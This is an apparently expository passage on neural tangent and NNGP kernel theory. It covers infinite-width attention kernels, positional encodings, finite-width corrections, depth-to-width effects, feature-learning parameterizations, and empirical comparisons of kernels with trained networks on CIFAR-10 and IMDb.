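### Two sequences of two tokens

The sequences x = (p, q) and x′ = (q, p) contain the same tokens in opposite order. Before attention, the entries of K(x, x′) are 0.5 for equal positions and 1 for different positions, and Θ equals K after a single dense layer. The next table compares the entries for position 1, which holds p in x and q in x′.

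| Attention | K: x with x | K: x with x′ | Ratio | Θ: x with x | Θ: x with x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Softmax, 1/n, independent W_Q and W_K | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Softmax, 1/n, W_Q = W_K | 0.765 | 0.735 | 0.961 | 2.295 | 2.205 | 0.961 |
| Softmax, 1/√n, infinitely many heads | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.972 | 2.56 | 2.40 | 0.938 |
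| Raw scores, 1/√n, infinitely many heads | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 8.75 | 0.5 |

With the softmax, the outputs at both positions are close to the average of p and q, so the layer makes the positions almost indistinguishable. The query and key matrices contribute only 0.09 to the tangent kernel value of 2.56.

Raw scores leave the ratio at 0.5 because they multiply the whole table K(x, x′) by one number, Σ_r Σ_r′ K_rr′², which is 2.5 for x with x′ and for each sequence with itself. Hron and colleagues remark that layer normalization after the attention removes this number. It does here, but in general a factor remains that depends on how similar the two sets of tokens are, regardless of order. For example, the sequences (p, q) and (p, p) both start with p, but after raw-score attention and normalization their similarity at position 1 is 2.5/√(2.5 · 4) = 0.79.

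The summary table of kernels in *Infinite attention* normalizes Θ by its own diagonal, but Θ should be divided by the same factor as K, as in the rule for layer normalization in residual networks.

### Positional encodings

Attention treats its input as an unordered set. If average pooling follows the layer, x and x′ have a similarity of exactly 1 under every rule in the table. Transformers therefore add a vector to each token that depends on its position. If these vectors are random, with covariance R_ss′ between positions, and the layer mixes them with the tokens in proportions that preserve the variance, the incoming kernel becomes

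αK_ss′(x, x′) + (1 − α)R_ss′,

with α between 0 and 1. Take α = 1/2 and independent vectors for each position, so that R is the identity matrix. The table for x with x′ then has entries of 0.75 for equal positions and 0.5 for different ones, and the table for x with itself has 1 and 0.25. After raw-score attention and average pooling, the similarity is 1.625/2.125 = 0.765 instead of 1, so the kernel now depends on the order.

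Independent vectors do not tell the layer which positions are close together. Hron and colleagues instead let R_ss′ fall off with the squared distance between the positions, like a Gaussian curve. For text they measure the distance between relative positions, so the fourth word of seven and the second of nine are |4/7 − 2/9| apart. They use this R in two kernels:

- the structured kernel, which is softmax attention with constant scores and this R mixed into the incoming kernel;
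- the residual kernel, αK(x, x′) + (1 − α)R K(x, x′) Rᵀ, which comes from a network with a skip connection around the attention layer.

In the residual kernel, the attention weights R depend only on positions, not on tokens, so the kernel effectively applies a fixed blur over nearby positions. With a flattened readout, it closely resembles local average pooling.

### Finite networks against the kernels

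To test the infinite-head kernel, Hron and colleagues sampled random networks with one convolutional layer and two softmax attention layers. The inputs were CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, and the number of heads was the square root of the number of channels. The limit has no closed form, so they estimated it from 2,048 random draws of the attention scores. The empirical kernel approached this limit as they averaged more networks and made each network larger.

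They also trained finite networks with four convolutional layers followed by one attention layer on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and tried replacing the softmax. The table gives the best percentage accuracy on 5,000 held-out images, averaged over three runs.

| Layer normalization | Softmax | ReLU of the scores | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.10 | 69.68 | 70.46 |
| In each head | 68.96 | 77.40 | 75.28 |
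| After combining the heads | 71.70 | 79.00 | 79.56 |

Using raw scores instead of the softmax improved these finite networks by six to eight points but made almost no difference in kernel regression. An advantage in trained networks therefore need not appear in the infinite-width limit.

### Accuracy on images and text

Hron and colleagues put a single attention layer after eight convolutional layers with ReLU units and ran kernel regression on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They chose the settings on a subset of 6,000 images, where a second attention layer gave no significant gain. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

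| Kernel | Regression with K | Regression with Θ |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened, no attention | 65.54 | 66.27 |
| Global average pooling | 77.85 | 77.39 |
| Local average pooling | 80.36 | 79.71 |
| Structured attention | 80.55 | 79.93 |
| Residual attention | 80.72 | 80.10 |

Both attention kernels clearly beat global pooling, but their lead over local pooling is at most 0.4 points, or about 40 of the 10,000 test images. The local pooling results use a shift chosen by cross-validation. Choosing the shift on the test images instead gave 80.78% with K, as reported earlier, slightly above the best attention kernel. The weights of the most accurate attention kernel don't depend on the image, so these results are no evidence that comparing queries with keys helps a kernel.

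For text, they classified film reviews from the IMDb dataset as positive or negative, representing each word by a pretrained vector. With 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, averaging the word vectors and fitting a linear model gave 84.98% accuracy. Dense ReLU layers after the averaging raised this to 85.82% with K, and an attention layer before the averaging raised it to 86.09% with either kernel. The best trained models at the time reached 97.4%.

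A smaller test, with 3,200 training and 1,600 test reviews, compared strong and weak word vectors. The table again gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | 300-dimensional vectors, K | 300-dimensional vectors, Θ | 50-dimensional vectors, K | 50-dimensional vectors, Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, then dense layers | 83.75 | 83.81 | 74.44 | 74.88 |
| Convolutions, then average | 84.69 | 84.88 | 81.00 | 80.31 |
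| Attention, then average | 83.56 | 84.00 | 80.88 | 81.06 |

With weak vectors, the kernels that combine neighbouring words gain about six points. The differences between attention and convolution are within the sampling error, which is about one point for 1,600 reviews. The attention models could also contain convolutional layers, so the test does not isolate the effect of attention.

### Full transformer blocks

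A transformer block combines attention with skip connections, layer normalization and a small dense network. With constant scores, the Tensor Programs theorems cover the whole block. Agazzi and colleagues' error bound relies on the law of large numbers for the scores, so it does not extend to the 1/√n scaling. Sakai and colleagues' theorem covers that scaling with finitely many heads, but only for a single attention layer, and they describe extending it to several layers as challenging.

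With infinitely many heads, K and Θ can be propagated through full softmax blocks. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, worked out how much computation this takes when each attention layer is estimated by sampling its scores. The score covariance is a product of two kernel entries, so one can draw a d × d score matrix by multiplying a random matrix on both sides by a matrix factor of K. For m training sequences and M samples, a prediction takes on the order of mMd³ operations and has an error of order √(m/M). The computation grows linearly with depth, but the error can grow exponentially.

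Running a finite transformer takes about d² operations, so an attention kernel is slower to evaluate than the network. Davidovich and Ringel use the d³ running time of the kernel to bound what an infinitely wide transformer can learn. If such a transformer solves a problem at every size after seeing only a few extra examples of the larger sizes, then an algorithm with a running time of roughly d³ solves almost all instances of the problem. For predictions with K, they also bound the gap between a finite transformer and its infinite-width limit, and for Θ they assume a bound of the same form.

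Results on training cover narrower cases or assume more:

- *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) shows that, with many independent heads, the empirical tangent kernel of a shallow transformer converges to a fixed kernel. The weights that compute the attention contribute a nonzero part, which vanished under the scaling of an earlier analysis.
- *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) states that the tangent kernel of a network with transformer layers stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights, if the network is wide enough.
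- *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) considers attention without trainable weights, followed by a ReLU network. The tangent kernel is then the ordinary ReLU kernel applied to the outputs of the attention. The title states its conclusion about finite networks.
- *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) leaves the fixed-kernel setting. Its assumptions hold for a multi-layer transformer that normalizes the input of each block, if the last dense block is wide enough.
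- *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) lets the depth grow too, and proves that gradient flow converges exponentially fast while the tangent kernels of the attention layers stay well conditioned.

The scaling of the scores and the number of heads also matter when the network learns features. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, found that when the size of the queries and keys grows and the number of heads is fixed, only the 1/n scaling gives a stable limit under stochastic gradient descent. All heads then become identical, so the layer acts like a single head. In vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps, the variance of the attention scores between heads fell as 1/n² with the 1/n scaling but did not fall with the 1/√n scaling. If the number of heads grows instead and each head keeps a finite size, the heads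 stay different throughout training and the network's output becomes deterministic.

All the kernel rules above assume a fixed number of tokens, but language models process sequences that can be longer than the layer is wide. *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) lets the sequence length grow in proportion to the width, with orthogonal tokens and a fixed number of heads. It finds that, once 1/d is subtracted from every attention weight, the output has the same distribution of singular values as if each head used its raw scores plus independent Gaussian noise. If the scores have variance 1, as here, the noise has variance e − 2 ≈ 0.718. The singular values of a random layer's output also determine how a linear readout trains on that output, so the result predicts the readout's training loss, but it does not cover training the attention layer itself.

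## Networks of finite width and networks that learn features

The recursions for K and Θ only approximately describe a network of finite width, such as a dense network with four layers of about 20 GELU units each. The network's outputs are not quite Gaussian, and its tangent kernel varies between random draws of the weights and changes during training. All three effects shrink as the width n grows.

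### Corrections of order 1/n

The average kernels of random finite networks have expansions in powers of 1/n:

E[K̂] = K + K₁/n + …,  E[Θ̂] = Θ + Θ₁/n + ….

For ReLU units and two hidden layers, K₁ is within reach of a hand calculation. For the points p and q, 60 degrees apart, the covariance that enters the second hidden layer varies around 0.609. T is a curved function, so the average of T over these random covariances differs slightly from T(0.609) = 0.684. Expanding T to second order gives

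E[K̂(p, q)] ≈ 0.684 − 0.097/n.

At width 1, this formula gives 0.587, and the exact value is 0.609. At width 20, the shift is only 0.005, while K̂(p, q) in a single network has a standard deviation of about 0.52. Detecting the shift therefore requires averaging over tens of thousands of networks.

The outputs' deviation from a Gaussian is also of order 1/n. For example, the fourth moment of a network with one hidden layer exceeds the Gaussian value by 15/n.

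The movement of the kernel during training leads to a chain of equations. Golikov and colleagues define a sequence of higher-order kernels that starts with O₁ = f and O₂ = Θ̂. Each next one is the inner product of the gradient of the previous one with the gradient of the output. Under gradient flow on the squared error, and for a single training input, each kernel drives the one before it:

dO_s/dt = O_(s+1) · (y − f).

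The chain is infinite, but its later terms are small. In the linear network with one hidden layer from the discussion of training, O₃ = 4f/n, O₄ = 4Θ̂/n and O₅ = 16f/n². To order 1/n, one can therefore treat O₄ as constant and solve only the three equations for f, Θ̂ and O₃.

### Recursions for the corrections

The layer-by-layer method extends to these terms. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) gives rules for deriving the recursions from Feynman diagrams, small graphs that particle physicists use to keep track of the terms in an expansion around a Gaussian distribution. Here the expansion parameter is 1/n.

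To order 1/n, the mean corrections K₁ and Θ₁ and five further functions, each of four inputs, describe a random network. Of these five, V measures how far the pre-activations are from jointly Gaussian, two describe how the tangent kernel fluctuates, and two describe how these fluctuations depend on the pre-activations. Six more functions contain the second and third derivatives of the output, which determine how the kernel changes during training.

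To derive each function's recursion over layers, one draws every diagram that the rules allow at order 1/n and translates it into a formula. One of the functions that link the tangent kernel to the pre-activations has only two diagrams. In the first, both halves pass through the same hidden unit, which adds a new Gaussian average of activations and slopes. In the second, they pass through different units, which carries over the value from the layer below. The recursion for Θ₁, which was new, has five diagrams, with contributions from K₁, Θ₁, V and both linking functions of the previous layer.

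For ReLU units and a single input of length one, the recursion for V adds 5 at every hidden layer. After L layers, the variance of K̂(x, x) is exactly (1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1, which is 5L/n to leading order in 1/n.

For GELU units the Gaussian averages are integrals over up to four dimensions with no closed formula, so Guillen and colleagues reduced most of them to lower-dimensional integrals and computed these numerically. They compared the results at the fourth layer with averages over a million random networks for K and 100,000 for Θ. Above a width of about 20, the corrected kernels closely matched the sampled ones, even at widths where the infinite-width values were still visibly off.

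For the ReLU and any other activation that satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z) for positive c, the average of Θ̂(x, x) equals its infinite-width value at every width, and only pairs of distinct inputs have a finite-width correction. A test on five million random four-layer ReLU networks confirmed this.

All of these results concern dense networks at initialization. The rules also cover the functions that govern the first movement of the kernel, but the published tests do not follow a network through training. Guillen and colleagues see no conceptual obstacle to extending the approach to other architectures, though the rules would need to be modified.

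### Depth divided by width

A correction of 5L/n suggests that the width alone does not determine how good the infinite-width description is. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved this for ReLU networks of any depth. For a single input, the second moment of the tangent kernel, relative to the square of its mean, lies between two constant multiples of

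exp(5L/n).

Each hidden layer multiplies the second moment of K̂(x, x) by 1 + 5/n, so the second moment is (1 + 5/n)ᴸ and grows exponentially with depth. The standard deviation of K̂(x, x) is 0.79 for ten hidden layers of width 100 and 0.80 for a hundred hidden layers of width 1,000.

With 100 layers of width 100, the standard deviation of K̂(x, x) is about 11, while its mean is still 1. The typical network has K̂(x, x) near 0.08, and a few networks with very large values raise the mean to 1. When the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/n_l over the layers replaces L/n, so one narrow layer can add more to the sum than many wide ones.

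Hanin and Nica also computed the average change of Θ̂(x, x) after one gradient step on x. Relative to the kernel, and per unit of learning rate, it is of order

(L²/(n·n₀)) · exp(5L/n),

where n₀ is the input dimension. At fixed depth this falls like 1/n, but if the depth grows in proportion to the width, the kernel can keep moving however wide the network is. They conjecture a regime of weak feature learning in which L/n is small but not zero, since networks with a large L/n are numerically unstable. The theorem covers one step on one input, so it leaves open whether the movement helps prediction.

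*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) extends the analysis to trained networks. Its prediction for a finite-width network is the kernel prediction plus further terms. Eight ratios that depend on width and depth determine the relative size of these terms.

A good initialization limits this growth but cannot remove it. Guillen and colleagues prove that if the weight variance keeps K from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth, then no joint statistic of the pre-activations and the tangent kernel grows or shrinks exponentially at any order in 1/n. This is compatible with the exponential above, because the coefficient of 1/nᵏ in the expansion of (1 + 5/n)ᴸ grows only like Lᵏ, and the exponential appears when all the orders are summed.

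### One network under two scalings

So far the kernel moves only because the network is finite. A different scaling of the output makes it move at infinite width too. Take a linear network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/(γ√n)) Σ_j v_j w_j·x,

and train it with learning rate γ². The choice γ = 1 is the NTK parameterization. The choice γ = √n gives an output factor of 1/n and a learning rate of n, and is called the mean-field scaling. The learning rate compensates for the smaller output, so the output starts to move at the same speed for every γ.

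Let u_j = w_j·p, and train on the single input p with target y. Then

du_j/dt = −γ(f − y)v_j/√n,

so a hidden unit moves by order 1/√n under the NTK parameterization and by order 1 under the mean-field scaling. The kernel that drives the output, including the learning rate, is Θ̂ = (1/n) Σ_j (u_j² + v_j²), and it obeys

Θ̂_t² = Θ̂_0² + 4γ²(f_t² − f_0²)/n.

Suppose the output starts at 0, the kernel starts at 2 and the target is 1. With γ = 1, the kernel ends at about 2 + 1/n. With γ = √n, it ends at √8 ≈ 2.83 at any width.

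The hidden representation also changes. In the mean-field limit, training turns each u_j into 1.099u_j + 0.455v_j and does not change the component of w_j orthogonal to p. The average of u_j² rises from 1 to 1.41, so the hidden layer stretches its inputs along the direction that mattered for the task. The cosine between the hidden representations of p and q rises from 0.5 to 0.566.

The output at q is 0.5 under both scalings, but a second task distinguishes them. If we discard the output weights, keep the trained hidden layer fixed, and fit new output weights to a target of 1 at q, the prediction at p is 0.64 under the feature-learning scaling, compared with 0.5 for a fresh random hidden layer. Under the NTK parameterization, the first task has no effect on the second in the infinite-width limit.

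Networks in the kernel limit do not learn features. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call this a fatal weakness of the limit as a model of practical networks, because pretraining on one task and reusing the features on another is central to modern deep learning. They prove that pretraining in the kernel limit is no better than random initialization, even if all layers are then trained on the second task.

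### Laziness as a choice of scale

Width is not what makes a network lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any differentiable model becomes lazy if one multiplies its output by a large enough number α. Training stays close to the linearized model when

‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here h(w₀) is the initial output, Dh its first derivative with respect to the weights and D²h its second. The ratio is small when the error can disappear before the weights have moved far enough to change the gradients.

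Multiplying the output by α divides the ratio by α, as long as the initial output stays close to zero. In the linear example α is 1/γ, so a very small γ keeps the kernel constant even in a network of two units. A small α brings a network out of the lazy regime.

For a network with one hidden layer and output factor α(n), Chizat and colleagues bound the average ratio by a multiple of 1/√n + 1/(nα(n)). The network therefore becomes lazy whenever nα(n) grows without limit, as it does for the factor 1/√n of the NTK parameterization. The factor 1/n is the borderline case, because nα(n) then stays constant.

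They trained a student network on data from a teacher, a fixed ReLU network with three hidden units. When the student's initial weights were small, its hidden units turned toward the teacher's three directions. When the initial weights were large, the student fitted the training data while its weights hardly moved, and in 100 dimensions its test error was worse. The convolutional networks they tested on images also lost accuracy as they became lazy, until they did no better than some classical linear methods.

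### Maximal updates in deep networks

With several hidden layers, there are more ways to distribute the scale. Yang and Hu consider every scheme in which the size of the initial weights and the learning rate of each layer are powers of n. The table lists these powers for three schemes, in terms of the weights W that multiply the activations.

| | Standard, learning rate 1/n | NTK parameterization | Maximal update |
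|---|---|---|---|
| Initial size of input weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Initial size of hidden weights | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Initial size of output weights | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate, input weights | 1/n | 1 | n |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| Learning rate, output weights | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Change in a hidden activation | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 |

The standard scheme needs the small learning rate because of the output layer. The output weights have size 1/√n, and so does the gradient at each hidden unit. A gradient step with learning rate η changes each unit in proportion to its output weight, so the n changes are aligned and their sum moves the output by about ηn. A learning rate much above 1/n therefore makes the output explode. In experiments with two-hidden-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell like 1/n in the standard scheme,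 as expected, and stayed constant with maximal updates.

Smaller output weights remove the obstacle. The hidden layers can then use a learning rate n times as large, but the first layer would still not change, so its learning rate is raised by another factor of n. Yang and Hu prove that the resulting maximal update parameterization is the only stable scheme of this kind in which every layer changes as much as it can. For networks with one hidden layer, it is the same as the mean-field scaling.

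They also prove that if a scheme keeps the activations and outputs finite and the output changes during training, its infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers networks with tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU as the activation. It fails for linear networks, where training only the first layer under the mean-field scaling does both.

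The dichotomy also implies that no scheme has an infinite-width limit that adds a few higher-order kernels to Θ, since such a rule would fit neither case. These terms of the 1/n expansion exist only at finite width.

### What happens to the layer recursion

At initialization, the hidden layers of a maximal-update network still have the kernels given by the layer recursion, but the output tends to zero for every input as the width grows. The random network therefore has no Gaussian process prior over functions, and K no longer describes its outputs.

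The recursion breaks down after the first gradient step. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one-dimensional input, a hidden unit starts with weight u and scaled output weight v, both standard Gaussians. After one step on an input ξ with error χ, the weight is

u − χξ·v·φ′(uξ).

If ξ is positive, the units with negative u do not change, and the others receive an extra random amount proportional to v. The new pre-activations are not Gaussian, so T and Ṫ, which are averages over Gaussian variables, no longer apply.

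Yang and Hu replace the two kernels with a longer calculation. They write all of training as one tensor program and track the distribution of a typical unit in each layer at each training step. The forward pass gives the output as an average over this distribution, the output gives the error, and the error changes the distribution for the next step. This recursion runs over training steps as well as layers. It depends on the training targets, so it must be repeated for every task, whereas one pass through the layers computes K and Θ without the targets.

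The feature-learning limit takes little computation for a linear network with one hidden layer, because an infinitely wide network with d inputs and d_o outputs trains exactly like a network of width d + d_o with a particular fixed initialization. Yang and Hu used this to compute the limit for Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors from text, and for recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks the feature-learning limit did better than both the kernels and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they widened. The feature-learning limit's word vectors separated American cities from states, while the kernel limit's were essentially random.

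No full theory of this regime exists yet. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) note in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* that few limits have explicit solutions and that a complete classification for neural networks is still open. They worked out the regimes of a simpler model, which approximates a large table of numbers by a sum of products. Depending on how the table's size, the number of products and the initial weights scale together, the model can be in a kernel regime, a mean-field regime, or one where most of training goes into shrinking its large initial output. The kernel regime does not exist in their symmetric version of the model, where the factors of each product share their weights.

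Huang and Deng describe dynamical mean-field theory as the main way to go beyond the fixed kernel. It uses self-consistent equations to track how the distributions of the hidden units evolve. They add that the change from lazy to feature-learning behaviour is abrupt in some models and gradual in others.

### Targets that no fixed kernel learns quickly

For some tasks, fixing the kernel in advance is provably a large disadvantage. Kernel regression on m training inputs always returns a linear combination of the m functions k(·, x_i), which do not depend on the targets.

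Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere in d dimensions and the target is a degree-k polynomial in a·x with no lower-degree part, where a is an unknown direction. Rotating a moves the target within a space of functions whose dimension N is roughly dᵏ/k!. If all directions are equally likely, the m functions capture on average at most a fraction m/N of the target's variance. This bound holds for K, Θ and any other kernel chosen before seeing the targets.

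For d = 100 and k = 3, N is 171,600, so with 10,000 examples no such kernel explains more than 6% of the variance on average. A network that can turn its hidden weights toward the unknown direction a needs to find only the 100 coordinates of a and a function of one variable.

Whether gradient descent finds them is a separate question. Yang and Hu cite work in which the mean-field limit, but not the kernel limit, learns such low-dimensional structure with an error bound that does not depend on d. The three-unit teacher of Chizat and colleagues also has this kind of structure. Photographs are a less extreme case, since convolution and pooling already build much of the relevant structure into the kernel.

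### Finite networks against their kernels

Lee and colleagues (2020) ran the largest controlled comparison and found that neither kernels nor finite networks were better in every case. They trained dense networks with three layers and convolutional networks with eight, changing one training choice at a time. On CIFAR-10, the kernels of dense networks outperformed the finite networks, even when the networks were trained with a large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping, but finite convolutional networks with pooling outperformed their kernels. The effects of the training choices varied with the architecture.

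| Change to the finite network | Dense | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large learning rate, standard scheme | about +1 point | about +5 points | about +1 point |
| Large learning rate, NTK parameterization | about +2 points | little effect | about +2 points |
| Subtracting the initial output | faster and more accurate | faster and more accurate | little effect |
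| Averaging many networks | matches the kernel | more accurate | clearly beats the kernel |

Most of the dense networks' deficit comes from the part of the random initial function that each trained network keeps, which averaging removes. Pooled networks still outperform their kernel after averaging, so their advantage has another source, probably feature learning.

Weight decay helped every architecture by one or two points. It is also one of the ways practical training leaves the kernel regime, because it pulls the weights toward zero, whereas regularized regression with Θ corresponds to a penalty on their distance from their initial values.

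With a tuned regularization term, regression with the NNGP kernel K usually beat regression with the neural tangent kernel Θ on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, and used about half the memory and computation. The regularization acts much like stopping training early. It also matters for numerical precision, because the small eigenvalues of a pooled kernel fall below single-precision rounding error at around 10,000 training images.

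The linearized pooled network did badly for a related reason. Pooling worsens the conditioning of the kernel matrix by a factor equal to the number of pixels, here 1,024. After more than ten million steps, the linearized network still fitted under 90% of the training images. It reached about 70% test accuracy, below both the exact kernel and the ordinary finite network, so a finite linear model can be a poor substitute for either.

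### A test on data made from the kernel

In January 2025, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) more directly challenged the claim that wide trained networks predict like kernel regression, in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They drew 1,000 values of a random function on 15-dimensional inputs, using the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer as the covariance, and trained on two thirds of them. The networks had 10,000 units per hidden layer. The table gives the root mean squared test error over 50 trials.

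| Method | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Regression with Θ, with biases | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Regression with Θ, without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Regression with K | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Laplace kernel, unrelated to networks | 0.104 (no layers) | – |

The networks' errors were about three times those of the kernels. Adding a second layer improved the network but not the kernels. The NNGP kernel K, which does not account for training, did as well as the neural tangent kernel Θ. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

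The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The equivalence with kernel regression holds when training runs to convergence, but these networks trained for only 3,000 epochs (passes through the data), or 6,000 with two layers, at a learning rate of 0.002. This corresponds to a training time of roughly 10 at most in the gradient-flow formulas, and less if the loss averages over batches. By then, the networks have hardly begun to learn the components of the target with eigenvalues far below 0.1.

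Such components are probably common here because the bias dominates the first layer. Two inputs at a right angle have a correlation of 0.94 there, so the nonlinear part of the kernel has little to distinguish. A fair comparison would use the theory's prediction at that finite time. The two-layer network also trained for twice as long, which could account for its lower error. The theory is also consistent with K and Θ predicting equally well on a smooth task.

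The result does show how slowly a wide network can approach its kernel at an ordinary learning rate. The theorem still holds, but this seriously limits its use for predicting real training runs.

### The kernel as a measuring instrument

Much recent work still uses the kernel but no longer assumes that it is fixed. The training equation for the outputs holds at any width if it uses the empirical kernel, the matrix of gradient inner products at the current weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) starts from this matrix instead of the infinite-width limit.

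Computing that matrix directly is expensive. With 1,000 examples and ten million weights, the table of gradients has 10¹⁰ entries, or 40 gigabytes in single precision. Two shortcuts avoid most of this:

- A dense layer's contribution to the kernel is the product of its backward and forward factors, (b·b′)(a·a′) up to scale, which at width 1,000 takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.
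- Multiplying the kernel matrix by a vector needs only one backward pass and one forward pass of derivatives, without storing any gradients. This is enough to find the largest eigenvalues or to solve the regression equations step by step.

Guillen and colleagues list uses for such measured kernels, including searching for architectures without training them, explaining a trained model's predictions and estimating their uncertainty. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the kernel's eigenfunctions to study shortcuts, which are easy cues that a network learns instead of the intended ones. A network learns the directions with the largest eigenvalues first, so it learns a shortcut early if the shortcut is among them.

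Other work measures the kernel after training. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) takes a network trained on materials data and defines the distance between two materials as the distance between the network's gradients for them. Training brings materials with different compositions but related behaviour closer together and concentrates the kernel in a few leading directions.

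*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) develops a theory from the same observation, without assuming infinite width or a fixed kernel. The theory accounts for a drop in the effective number of dimensions between the initial network and the fitted one, which a fixed kernel cannot show. However, the trained kernel can explain what a particular network has learned only after training, because the layer rules cannot compute it in advance.
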